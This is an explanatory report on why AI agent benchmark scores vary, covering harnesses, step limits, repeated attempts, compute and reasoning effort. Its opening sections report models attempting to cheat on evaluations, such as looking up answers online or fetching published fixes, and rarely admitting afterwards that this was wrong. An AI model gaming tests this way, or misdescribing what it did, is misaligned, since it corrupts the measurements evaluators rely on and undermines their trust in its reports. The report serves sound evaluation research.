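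Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted attempts to cheat, including failed ones, in its own cybersecurity tests. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat, with no clear trend towards more or less cheating in more capable models. When asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, so asking them was unreliable. AISI reviews the records by hand before it publishes a score and knows of no successful cheating in its published results, so the attempt rates do not mean that its scores are inflated.

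### What leaks do to comparisons between labs

Leaked answers can change models' rankings as well as their scores, because some models have had more exposure to them than others. Developers train on different data, collected up to different dates. Anthropic's public web data for Claude Opus 4.6 runs to May 2025, nine months after the release of SWE-bench Verified. An earlier cutoff would leave less time for discussions of the benchmark to enter a model's training data.

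Exposure to leaked answers during a test also depends on the agent. In the medical study by Wang and colleagues, Tongyi DeepResearch found the answers to about 3% of the questions in the MedQA benchmark. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of the 100 MedQA questions they tested it on. On Cybench, with no rule against cheating, Anthropic's models tried to cheat in 44% of runs and Google's in 22%.

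Filtering can reduce contamination in the training data, but each lab does it differently and outsiders can't inspect the result. OpenAI recommends that developers honour canary strings, which are distinctive markers that benchmark designers put in their files so that others can find and remove them. This doesn't filter out copies of the answers in unmarked files, such as the same bug fix in Django's own code. Anthropic describes its decontamination as "not an exact science" and warns that leaks may have inflated Claude Opus 4.6's score of 99.8% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

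Evaluators can run the same benchmark with different internet access without noticing. CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation did not specify a setting, and CAISI learned of the difference only by reading the records that others had published. It now runs coding tests offline. In its cybersecurity tests, agents may install software and visit approved websites, because a total ban would also block legitimate work.

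Labs also differ in how carefully they check their runs for cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues tested models from seven developers. Four of these developers evaluate cybersecurity skills, and none of the four reports auditing those results for cheating. Anthropic excluded cheated runs from Claude Opus 4.7's coding scores but did not check its cybersecurity scores in the same way.

Missing checks matter most when an agent gets many attempts. Anthropic reported about 100% on Cybench for Claude Opus 4.6, counting a puzzle as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeded. If an agent has a 5% chance of finding the solution online in each attempt, it has a 79% chance of finding it at least once in 30 independent attempts (1 − 0.95³⁰).

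Two labs could therefore test the same model on the same tasks and publish very different scores. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 83% of the Cybench puzzles with no rule against cheating. A lab that rejected every suspicious pass would report 35% from the same runs. A lab that had told the model not to cheat would report 87%.

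## How the software around a model changes its score

A rule against cheating is a line in the prompt, and the prompt is one part of the harness, the software around the model. In published tests, switching harnesses without modifying the model changed its score by 0 to 48 percentage points.

### What a harness controls

A model that sees only a screenshot has to name the pixel to click. If it picks the right button but misjudges its position, the task may fail. With the accessibility tree, the same model only has to name the right entry. But a map or a chart may be missing from the tree, so a model that needs to read one does better with the screenshot.

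The available actions matter just as much. A model renaming 200 files with a mouse needs hundreds of steps, and one wrong click can spoil the result. With a command line, it can rename them all in one step. The coding harness mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line, while Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode add separate tools for finding, reading and editing files. Fewer tools sometimes work better. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists a case in which Vercel cut an agent's tools from 15 to 2 and the agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100%.

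A long run can also exceed the context window, the amount of text a model can read at once. mini-SWE-agent then ends the attempt, which usually fails. Claude Code and OpenCode automatically shorten the history so that the model can continue, but this can remove a detail it needs later. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an experiment in which better management of the history nearly doubled a small model's score when the window was only 20,000 tokens.

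Finally, the harness affects whether the agent corrects its mistakes. Terminus-2, a general-purpose harness, takes the model through planning, execution and completion in a fixed order. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin et al., 2026) reports that Terminus-2 has no built-in step for checking and correcting the work, whereas Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex let the model go back and revise. A model that writes a faulty program on its first try can therefore fail in Terminus-2 and succeed in Codex.

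The interface used to access a model can also change its score. Epoch AI cites the developer MiniMax, which reported that its model scored 23 points higher on a customer service benchmark through MiniMax's own interface than through the standard one.

In an extreme case, the harness accounts for nearly all of the score. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited their own benchmark, in which an agent collects trade records from an unreliable data service. The original harness retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Claude and Moonshot AI's Kimi both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. When the researchers left these steps to the models and compared the submitted records with the correct ones, scores ranged from 97% for Claude Fable 5 to zero for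 two older open models. Both changes were needed because the original grader had checked the form of the answer but not its content.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran the same models across nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service, using more than one harness on several of them. Before HAL, only two of the nine benchmarks had results from a single harness for at least four of HAL's models. Most earlier comparisons of these models therefore mixed differences between models with differences between harnesses.

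The main analysis covers nine models, some at two reasoning levels, and 21,730 task attempts, which cost about $40,000. Nearly every benchmark had a specialised harness from earlier work. Three benchmarks also had a general-purpose harness, and Online-Mind2Web had two web harnesses. Kapoor and colleagues ran most combinations only once because of the cost.

The specialised harness did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, and in 11 of 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a 50-task sample of SWE-bench Verified. Some of the gaps on the second benchmark are enormous:

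| Model | SWE-Agent (specialised) | General harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, low reasoning | 54% | 6% | 48 |
| o3 | 46% | 0% | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 46% | 12% | 34 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50% | 26% | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% | 42% | 12 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0% | 6% | −6 |

With 50 tasks, each score has a standard error of up to 7 points, so chance can't explain gaps of 30 or 40 points. The small, cheap o4-mini tied with Claude Opus 4.1 in SWE-Agent but was 36 points behind in the general harness. Since o3 fixed 23 of the 50 bugs in one harness, its score of zero in the other must reflect trouble with that harness.

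Kapoor and colleagues also used a language model to search run logs from several benchmarks for causes of failure. On AssistantBench, a set of web research questions, the task and the harness had conflicting instructions for cases where the agent could not find the information. The task required an empty answer, while the harness required a written answer and a flag set to "false". Some models then explained in the answer field why they were not answering, which lowered their scores.

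A harness can also inflate a score. The official harness for TAU-bench, a customer service benchmark, gave the model worked examples taken from the test itself. The HAL team had spent about $1,000 on runs with this harness before noticing the leak, and excluded all of those runs.

### Published gains from a better harness

Most other evidence comes from popular coding benchmarks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite a program that rewrote the harness for GPT-5.4 and raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%. Epoch AI reports that switching harnesses changes scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. *Self-Harness* (2026) and *Meta-Harness* (2026) describe two more programs that rewrite harnesses, and *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) lists official scores for two models in two harnesses.

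| Benchmark | Model | Lower score | Higher score | Gain in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | GLM-5 | 44.4% | 85.0% | 40.6 | *Self-Harness* |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grok 4 | 58.6% | 72–75% | 13–16 | Zhang, Xu and colleagues |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.9% | 74.7% | 11.8 | *LLM-as-a-Verifier* |
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.9% | 55.4% | 9.5 | Zhang, Xu and colleagues |
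| Terminal-Bench 2 | GPT-5.4 | 69.7% | 77.0% | 7.3 | Zhang, Xu and colleagues |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.7% | 76.4% | 1.7 | *Meta-Harness* |

The higher Grok 4 score comes from the harness of xAI, the model's developer, and the lower one from SWE-Agent.

A list like this probably overstates the typical effect, because people tend to publish a new harness when it beats the old one. Tuning to the test may also explain part of the gains. *Self-Harness* also reports improvements on held-out tasks, but its program appears to have checked each change against those tasks before keeping it, so they were not fully held out.

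*How good is your harness?* (ICML 2026) estimates how much models and harnesses each contribute to agents' scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0. It found that choosing the best harness raised scores about as much as choosing the best model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey that analyses the same benchmark's leaderboard, also found score differences between harnesses well above the reported standard errors. It adds that a good harness still needs a model that can plan, write code and find its own mistakes.

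### Tests that found little or no gain

In February 2026 METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, asked whether its simple harnesses were limiting models' performance. METR measures a model's time horizon, roughly how long people take to do tasks that the model can complete half the time. One harness, ReAct, is a plain loop of acting and observing. The other, Triframe, has copies of the model propose several actions and rate them, then carries out the highest-rated one.

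METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in both ReAct and Claude Code, and GPT-5 in both Triframe and Codex. To estimate the uncertainty, it repeated each comparison on many random resamples of the data, a method called bootstrapping. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, which is close to an even split. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe did better in most resamples, but not often enough to rule out chance.

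METR had an interest in showing that its earlier measurements were sound, but it looked for technical faults in tasks where the commercial harnesses had done much worse and corrected the scores where it found them. If anything, this favoured Claude Code and Codex. One likely reason for the result is that both products are designed to work with a user present. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering to do more work, although there was no user to reply. METR did not test GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model that may work better in Codex.

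Vats and Golev found in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* that the harness affected efficiency much more than success. They ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. Pass rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses, and only the largest gap was clearly distinguishable from zero. But tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Each harness also had its own typical failures, which appeared with both models. In OpenCode, for example, agents tended to idle until time ran out.

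Liu and Han ran seven models on tasks from SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. They also reran models in the same harness with nothing changed, a control that most of these studies lack. In early runs with web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts, so Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off web access.

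On the 45 hardest tasks, each of the three harnesses scored highest with two of the seven models, and two harnesses tied for the highest score with the remaining model. Averaged over the models, the harnesses differed by at most 1.5 points. Switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. Liu and Han also ran four models on 445 other tasks, and in eight of twelve comparisons they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points between harnesses.

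The exceptions went in opposite directions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses on the larger set. Many of the model's replies reached the maximum length, and OpenCode did not ask the model to continue them. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent.

Shi and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons, with eight models, 54 benchmarks and 6,627 tasks. They tested every model in Terminus-2 and in its developer's own harness, three times each. After they adjusted for benchmark difficulty, the gap between the best and worst model was 5.2 times as large as the gap between the best and worst harness.

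### Why the estimates differ

How much a new harness raises a score depends a lot on the quality of the harness it replaces. On Terminal-Bench 2, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 11.8 points when it moved from Terminus-2 to Terminus-KIRA, a carefully hand-tuned harness. The automatic search in *Meta-Harness* then added only 1.7 points, or about 8 of 445 attempts, which could easily be chance. HAL's general harness left far more room for improvement than the products in METR's test did.

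A harness can also score poorly because a tester connected it badly to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a five-harness study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one. Some models depend on a particular harness because their developers trained them on runs in it. Liu and Han also cite a study in which such models lost up to 29 points in another harness.

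The choice of models matters too. To compare the effects directly, Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each:

| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

In one study, changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one harness moved it by only 2.5 to 5. The researchers had picked models with similar scores on a public leaderboard and harnesses that were meant to differ, including a minimal one that did not retry after an error. Shi and colleagues did nearly the reverse, testing models that ranged from the tiny GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6 and only harnesses that people actually use. Both results can be right, because how much the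 harness matters compared with the model depends on which harnesses and models are tested.

The harness seems to matter more on harder tasks. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 harder tasks and by about 2 points on the 445 easier ones. Long tasks involve more errors to recover from and more history to manage, but luck could also have widened the gap on a set of only 45 tasks.

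The effect of sample size is easy to calculate. Suppose two equally good harnesses run the same n tasks and get different outcomes on a share d of them. The standard error of the difference between their scores is

SE = √(d/n)

With Liu and Han's figure of 13% for d, the standard error is 5.4 points for 45 tasks and 1.7 points for 445. A difference usually has to be about twice its standard error to be distinguishable from chance, so it would need to be 11 points on the small set and 3.4 on the large one. Terminal-Bench 2 has 89 tasks, so at the same rate of disagreement the standard error for two single runs would be 3.8 points. The rise from 69.7% to 77.0% would then be just under twice the standard error, although averaging several runs would make it more convincing.

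### When a harness changes the ranking

If a better harness added the same number of points to every model, it would make scores from different labs hard to compare but leave the ranking within any one harness intact. In practice, some harnesses suit some models better than others, which statisticians call an interaction. HAL's results on the 300 tasks of Online-Mind2Web contain a clear example:

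| | SeeAct | Browser-Use | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 127 tasks (42.3%) | 96 tasks (32.0%) | 37.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 110 tasks (36.7%) | 120 tasks (40.0%) | 38.3% |
| GPT-5's lead | 17 tasks | −24 tasks | −1.2 points |

GPT-5 wins by 17 tasks in SeeAct and loses by 24 in Browser-Use. Without an interaction, its lead would be the same in both harnesses. The size of the interaction is the difference between the two leads:

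(17 − (−24)) / 300 = 41/300 = 13.7 points

This barely shows in the averages, where the two models differ by only 1.2 points and the two harnesses by 3.5. Among all the configurations that Kapoor and colleagues tested, GPT-5 ranked first of ten in SeeAct and seventh of twelve in Browser-Use.

If the four runs are independent, the interaction has a standard error of 5.6 points, so the 13.7-point interaction is unlikely to be due to chance, though it could be. Results from the other models strengthen the case that it is real. All four Claude configurations scored higher in Browser-Use, by about 3 to 10 points. Four of the five OpenAI configurations scored higher in SeeAct, by 10 to 13 points, while GPT-4.1 scored higher in Browser-Use.

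A harness may favour the model its developers tuned it for. On Terminal-Bench 2, Gemini 3.1 Pro led Claude Opus 4.6 by 5.6 points in the Terminus-2 harness. In Terminus-KIRA, which its developers had tuned for Opus, the two models scored almost the same, at 74.8% and 74.7%.

Technical faults can also reverse the ranking of two models. On GAIA, a set of 165 questions for AI assistants, HAL lists Claude Opus 4 at 57.6% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 37.0% in a research harness. In the general harness, Opus scored 30.3% and Sonnet 56.4%, a reversal far too large to be chance. With more reasoning switched on, Opus's score in the general harness rose to 64.8%, while Sonnet's rose by only 8 points, so a technical fault may have spoiled the 30.3% run. Kapoor and colleagues warn that if a provider refuses requests because a tester has sent too many, a harness that does not retry can record the failures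 as wrong answers.

Small reversals in ranking are often noise. In the experiment with three models and three harnesses, each model came first in one harness. Zhang, Xu and colleagues compared the order of each pair of models across each pair of harnesses, and count six reversals in nine comparisons. But if the three models were equally good and their order were decided by luck, the expected number would still be 4.5. In the improved harness, Kimi K2.6 beat GPT-5.4 by one attempt out of 200.

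*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models in five harnesses on banking conduct rules. One Qwen model came first, with 93.6%, when a reviewer checked its work, and last, with 82.1%, when it could find the rules only by searching. The paper treats the changes in rank as a warning against using a single harness, although its test of whether the harness affected the four models differently was inconclusive (p = 0.07).

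Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how well different harnesses agree on the ranking of models, mostly using HAL's data. In simplified notation, their measure is

agreement = (M + T/n) / (M + T/n + H + e/n)

Here M is the variance between models that persists across tasks and harnesses, T is the variance from models suiting particular tasks, H is the variance from models suiting particular harnesses, e is the remaining variance, and n is the number of tasks. A value of 1 means the harnesses agree perfectly.

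The estimates range from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web (95% interval 0.004 to 0.58) to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard (0.63 to 0.95). The intervals are wide because HAL used only two or three harnesses per benchmark, but these two do not overlap, so the harness probably matters more for rankings on Online-Mind2Web than on CORE-Bench Hard. The Online-Mind2Web estimate comes from the same runs as the GPT-5 and Claude example, so it does not independently confirm that example.

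Adding tasks cannot solve this problem. As n grows, T/n and e/n shrink towards zero, and the agreement approaches M/(M + H). If H is as large as M, the agreement can never exceed 0.5. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how reliably each benchmark ranks models across harnesses. For Online-Mind2Web, even unlimited similar tasks would raise this reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. Testing the same models in more harnesses would help more, because it averages out the advantage any one harness gives a particular model.

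## Step limits, repeated attempts and computing resources

Even with the same model and harness, a score depends on the step limit and resources the tester gives the agent for each task. In the OSWorld rerun, for example, o3's success rate rose from 9.1% to 23.0% when its step limit rose from 15 to 100. A tester can also allow extra attempts, a larger machine or longer reasoning, and each of these can raise a score by several points or more.

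### Step limits

An agent that runs out of steps before it finishes usually fails the task. If the limit has no other effect on its behaviour, then

score with limit L = share of tasks that the agent solves in L steps or fewer

This share can only grow as L rises, and it levels off once the limit is longer than nearly every run that would succeed. Most of the results that XLANG Lab collected for OSWorld, as Yutori reproduces them, have this shape:

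| System | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 58.1% | 62.9% |
| CoACT-1 | 39.8% | 56.4% | 59.9% |
| Agent S2.5 with o3 | 39.0% | 54.2% | 56.0% |
| Jedi-7B with o3 | 42.4% | 50.6% | 51.0% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 39.0% | 44.9% | 45.0% |
| AutoGLM-OS-9B | 46.3% | 47.3% | – |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 24.5% | 27.3% | 27.4% |

Most of these systems gained little beyond 50 steps, but o3 by itself gained almost 6 points between 50 and 100 steps, perhaps because it wasted many steps on clicks that missed. With Jedi, a small model that finds the right spot on the screen, o3 did far better in 15 steps than alone in 100.

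Comparing scores from runs with different step limits can hide progress. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with a limit of 15 steps, slightly less than the older Claude Sonnet 4 scored with 50 (43.9%). When both models had the same limit, the newer one led by 11.7 percentage points at 15 steps and 21.5 at 100.

Even when two systems have the same step limit, which one scores higher can depend on what that limit is. AutoGLM-OS-9B beat CoACT-1 by 6.5 points at 15 steps and lost to it by 9.1 at 50. This 15.6-point change is about three standard errors if the four runs are independent, so it is probably real. AutoGLM completes most of the tasks it can do in relatively few steps, while CoACT-1 needs more steps but eventually completes more tasks.

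Some scores in the full list fall as the step limit rises, which is impossible under the formula. Claude Sonnet 4 solved nine fewer tasks with 100 steps than with 50, but these were separate runs, so the drop is most likely due to chance.

Raising the step limit matters little if few runs reach the old limit. When Anthropic tested its Claude 4 models on TAU-bench, it raised the limit from 30 steps to 100 to make room for extra reasoning. Most runs still finished in under 30 steps, and only one took more than 50.

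The amount of work in a step also varies. In Agent S3, a harness from the company Simular Research, the agent can hand a job to a coding agent that writes and runs several programs before it reports back.

Forcing an agent to keep working is also different from allowing it to. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 496 tasks from seven benchmarks. Whenever an agent tried to stop, they told it to keep working, until the record of the run reached a set length. Accuracy usually rose at first, then levelled off or fell. With Qwen3-235B on search tasks, each increase in length up to 112,000 tokens brought a clear gain, but the increase to 128,000 did not. Some agents lost correct answers they had found in shorter runs. Feedback from GPT-5 raised scores, but they still levelled off.

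### Several attempts at each task

Another way to spend more is to run the agent several times on the same task. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, the attempts are independent, and a perfect checker picks out a success if there is one. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If an agent has a 40% chance of solving each task on any one attempt, and attempts are independent, its expected score is 40% with one attempt per task. With three attempts, where one success is enough, the expected score rises to 1 − 0.6³ = 78.4%, with the same model and harness. Researchers call this score pass@k, where k is the number of attempts.

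Real gains are smaller because attempts at the same task are correlated, so an agent that fails a task once will often fail it again. Suppose an agent always solves 20% of the tasks, solves another 40% half the time, and never solves the rest. Its average success rate is 40%, as before, but its pass@3 is only 20% + 40% × (1 − 0.5³) = 55%. If it solved the same 40% of tasks every time, extra attempts would not raise its score.

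Two sources show how far off the simple formula can be. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports repeated runs of Agent S3 on OSWorld. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of *GPT-6 Astra* gives results on SRE-Bench, where a model has to work out what a program does without seeing its source code.

| Agent | Benchmark | One attempt | Four attempts, by the formula | Four attempts, measured |
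|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 in Agent S3 | OSWorld | 62.6% | 98.0% | 74.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 in Agent S3 | OSWorld | 66.0% | 98.7% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | SRE-Bench | 55.9% | 96.2% | 68.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | SRE-Bench | 88.0% | over 99.9% | 99.2% |

The published OSWorld figures imply that, over ten runs with GPT-5, the agent solved about 128 of the 361 tasks in every run, 159 in some runs and 74 in none. Extra attempts can help only with the 159 tasks that it solved in some runs.

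### Choosing among the attempts

A pass@k score reflects practical performance only if someone can recognise the successful attempt. A customer who receives four versions of a spreadsheet may not know which one is right, so a usable system has to choose one itself. With GPT-5 and four attempts, Agent S3 scored 66.5% on OSWorld when it chose automatically. A perfect choice would have scored 74.7%, so automatic selection achieved about a third of the possible gain over a single attempt.

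The method of choosing among attempts makes a large difference to the score. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had a model compare the screenshots before and after each action and write down what had changed. A second model then read the accounts of all the attempts side by side and picked one attempt. With ten attempts by the smaller GPT-5 Mini, this raised the score from an average of 49.8% to 60.2%. A version of WebJudge that rated each attempt separately reached only 50.4%, hardly better than picking at random.

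On the 159 tasks where GPT-5 sometimes succeeded, the new method chose correctly 78.4% of the time, compared with about 62% for a random pick. The researchers put its true accuracy at 92.8%, because OSWorld's scripts reject some valid solutions. However, they reviewed only the choices that the scripts had marked wrong, so the review could only raise the figure.

Li and colleagues found the same difficulty with other agents. Allowing four attempts instead of one raised the share of tasks with at least one success by roughly half on average. But every method of choosing among the attempts scored below that share, and some did worse when given more attempts. GPT-5 was generally worse at judging other models' attempts than those models were. Purpose-built selectors may narrow the gap. *TRACE* (2026) describes a small one for search agents that consistently did better than a majority vote.

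### Two scores in one announcement

Several of Anthropic's launch announcements report two scores on SWE-bench Verified, one from single attempts and a "high compute" score from several parallel attempts:

| Model | Launch | Single attempt | Parallel attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 72.7% | 80.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 77.2% | 82.0% |

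For the higher scores, Anthropic discarded any attempt that broke the project's existing tests, then had an internal scoring model pick the best of the rest. It did not use the benchmark's hidden tests. The footnotes don't include the number of attempts per task, so readers can't work out how much extra computing the higher scores required.

Sonnet 4 scored 80.2% with parallel attempts, higher than the 77.2% Sonnet 4.5 scored without them. A rival could make the newer model look worse by picking one number from each announcement. Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code* called the presentation of the Claude 4 scores arguably misleading, because users had no access to the setup that produced the higher numbers.

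Even the single-attempt score reflects a decision about how much computing to use. Anthropic's footnotes for the Sonnet 4.5 launch show that it prompted the model to use its tools as much as possible, ideally more than 100 times, and to write its own tests before starting on the problem.

OpenAI's announcement for GPT-6 Astra gives 88.0% on SRE-Bench for one attempt and 99.2% within four. The 99.2% counts a task as solved if any of the four attempts succeeds. Anthropic's 82.0% also reflects the mistakes of an automatic selector, so the two kinds of score should not be listed in the same column of a table.

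Averaging the results of repeated runs makes a score more precise without raising it. The 77.2% for Sonnet 4.5 is the average of ten runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs of individual SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that a score from one attempt per task could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the run.

### Simple retries against elaborate agents

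If extra attempts raise scores, a complicated agent may do well only because it calls the model more often. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues tested this on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming exercises. They reran three published agents that revise their code after it fails: LDB debugs it, LATS explores alternative versions, and Reflexion has the model write down what went wrong before it tries again.

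Kapoor and colleagues compared these agents with three simple strategies. Each one runs the model's code on the example tests that come with the exercise and tries again if the code fails:

- Retry asks the same model again, up to five attempts in all.
- Warming does the same but raises the temperature from 0 to 0.3 and then 0.5, so that later attempts differ more.
- Escalation starts with a cheap model, Llama-3 8B, and moves up through three more models to GPT-4.

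| Approach | Accuracy | Cost of all 164 exercises |
|---|---|---|
| LDB with GPT-4 | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| Warming with GPT-4 | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Retry with GPT-4 | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| GPT-4, one attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| LATS with GPT-4 | 88.0% | $134.50 |
| Reflexion with GPT-4 | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| LDB with GPT-3.5 | 80.2% | $0.63 |

Warming matched the best elaborate agent and cost less than half as much. LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and scored lower. None of the papers on the three agents had reported cost as a main result, and Kapoor and colleagues knew of no paper that had compared its agent with simple strategies like these on HumanEval.

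Escalation, which tried cheaper models before GPT-4, scored lower than a single attempt by GPT-4 because a cheaper model's wrong answer sometimes passed the example tests and ended the search.

The result is from 2024, and HumanEval suits retrying because its exercises come with tests that the agent can run. OSWorld gives the agent no such tests. Kapoor and colleagues also left open whether planning and reflection help on harder work such as SWE-bench. But a developer who credits a gain to a new design still needs to show that the plain model does worse with the same money for retries.

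### Memory, time and the machine

Agents that write software also need a computer to run it on. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of Anthropic's tasks failed because of container faults, mostly unrelated to the model's ability.

The cause was how Anthropic enforced memory limits. A container has a guaranteed amount of memory and a hard ceiling, and the system shuts it down if it goes over the ceiling. Anthropic had set both to the amount Terminal-Bench recommends for each task, so a momentary spike could end a run that was going well. The leaderboard's provider tolerated such spikes.

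Anthropic then ran the benchmark at six resource levels, from the strict limits to no limit, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strict limits (p < 0.01).

| Resources | Runs with infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| Strict limits | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | no clear difference (p = 0.40) |
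| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Increasing memory to as much as three times the recommended amount prevented crashes but barely changed the score, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. With even more memory, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while the infrastructure error rate fell by only 1.6. Fewer crashes could explain less than half of that gain, even if every rescued run had succeeded.

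Anthropic explains that generous limits let agents use methods that would otherwise be impossible. In a task that involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models begin by installing a large set of Python data science packages, which can use up the memory before they have written any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need little memory. The memory limit therefore partly determines which AI model does better.

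The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. On 227 problems with ten attempts each, scores were 1.54 points higher with five times the memory. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both the guaranteed amount and the ceiling, and advises readers to distrust leads under 3 points unless the setups match. It has rigorously tested the effect only on Claude models.

Time limits can cause failures in a similar way. How much an agent can do in an hour depends on the speed of the machine and of the servers running the model. Anthropic's engineers noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because of traffic on those servers, but they did not measure this. The company averaged its Terminal-Bench runs for Sonnet 4.5 over several days to smooth out such effects.

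Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0. They gave every task the same eight-hour limit, which leading models rarely or never reach. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes ran out of time or exceeded its maximum output, and the maintainers had not switched on a setting for longer outputs that might have helped. Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

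A slow machine can also spoil a desktop test before the agent starts. In one OSWorld task, the agent must paste a screenshot at the cursor. The setup commands press the down arrow eight times to put the cursor on the right line, but if the word processor is still loading, the key presses have no effect and the cursor ends up in the wrong place. XLANG Lab found that LibreOffice could take a minute to open for the first time on its cloud machines, and fixed the delay in the 2025 revision.

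### Reasoning effort and cost

Many current models have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning text they generate while working on a task. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's system card, reports that the Claude Fable 5 family scored 11.5% at low effort and 30.9% at maximum effort on FrontierCode, a test of difficult programming work. The older Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%, so the newer family would have ranked below it at low effort. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 had the highest score of any leading model even at medium effort.

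More effort can also worsen results. On Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business, Anthropic found that Fable 5 did best at high effort rather than at the maximum. The Decoder describes a coding task that Claude Opus 5 solved at low effort by changing one character. At a much higher setting, the model also rewrote 34 lines of surrounding code, which counted as an error because the benchmark penalises unnecessary changes.

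In the GPT-6 Astra announcement, OpenAI says its scores are "the maximum at any effort". These show the model's best performance, but scores in the same table may come from settings that use very different amounts of computing. Picking the best setting after seeing the results also lets chance raise the scores a little, as with the position of CUA's dock.

Some testers also limit the number of tokens a model can use. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, for example, describes a cap of 2 million tokens per task, excluding text cached from earlier steps. A model that thinks at length may reach such a cap even when a terser model stays well below it.

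A fairer comparison reports each score with the time or money used, preferably at several settings. One model is clearly better if it scores higher with the same resources or fewer. In OpenAI's simulations on OSWorld 2.0, for example, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% in about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% in about 75 minutes. If the more expensive system scores higher, the choice depends on what the extra points are worth. Making ten attempts per task instead of one raised the OSWorld score of Agent S3 with GPT-5 by 7.3 points, but the attempts alone cost $7.20 per task instead of $0.72.

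Kapoor and colleagues argue that the right measure of cost depends on the reader. Dollar prices fall over time and vary between providers, so a researcher comparing models may prefer to hold computing power constant. A company choosing a product needs the price. Token counts don't change when a provider cuts its prices, but one model's tokens can cost many times as much as another's.

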